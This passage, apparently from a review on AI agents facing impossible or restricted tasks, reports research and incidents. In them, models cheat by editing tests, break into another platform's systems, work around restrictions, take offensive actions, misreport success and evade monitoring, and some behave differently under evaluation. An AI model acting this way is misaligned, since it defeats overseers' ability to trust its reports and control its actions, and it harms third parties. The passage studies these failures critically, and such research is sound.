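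Removing access to a shortcut avoids some of these problems. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but the models also did worse on the original, solvable problems. Letting models read but not edit the tests restored their performance on those problems and still prevented some of the cheating. Giving models the option to flag a task reduced their performance on solvable problems fairly little, so they weren't giving up whenever a problem was difficult.

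### Incidents outside controlled experiments

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. According to *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, the agents had tasks that were impossible under their configuration, and they looked for workarounds instead of reporting the problem. The incident shows how far agents may go when their task has no honest solution, but not how much the impossibility contributed, because nobody ran the same agents on a solvable version for comparison.

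Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less serious cases, some involving government websites. In most of the cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal.

"Most" here refers to cases that Anthropic reported because Claude had done something unintended. If Claude met a thousand restrictions and obeyed 990 of them, someone who read only about the other ten could still conclude that it nearly always worked around restrictions. The cases are good evidence that a capable model sometimes treats a restriction as another obstacle to work around, but not of how often it does so or whether it does so more when the task is harder.

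In an earlier assessment of more serious security incidents, Anthropic found that its models kept to the exercises they were given and in some cases tried to stop. The researchers also edited a transcript to make it clearer that the exercise wasn't a simulation, and Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. That comparison tests whether the model's behaviour depended on believing the exercise was a simulation, but not whether it depended on the difficulty of the goal.

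Records of ordinary use give a better idea of how often such behavior occurs. Selena Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real programming sessions and found severe misreporting of success in about 2%, and severe evasion of monitoring about as often. These rates cover tasks of every kind, so the rate on the hardest ones could be much higher.

Behaviour in tests may also differ from behaviour in use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but giving it a purpose for the evaluation shifted the results substantially, in one direction if the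 purpose was correct and in the other if it was incorrect.

Some models may therefore push past an obstacle because they have misjudged what the test is for, and the high rates in experiments may overstate what happens in ordinary use. This matters less for the comparison between easy and hard puzzles, because both used the same artificial setting. But the comparison doesn't show how large the effect of difficulty would be in real work, where obstacles are usually less contrived and a person may be waiting for an answer.
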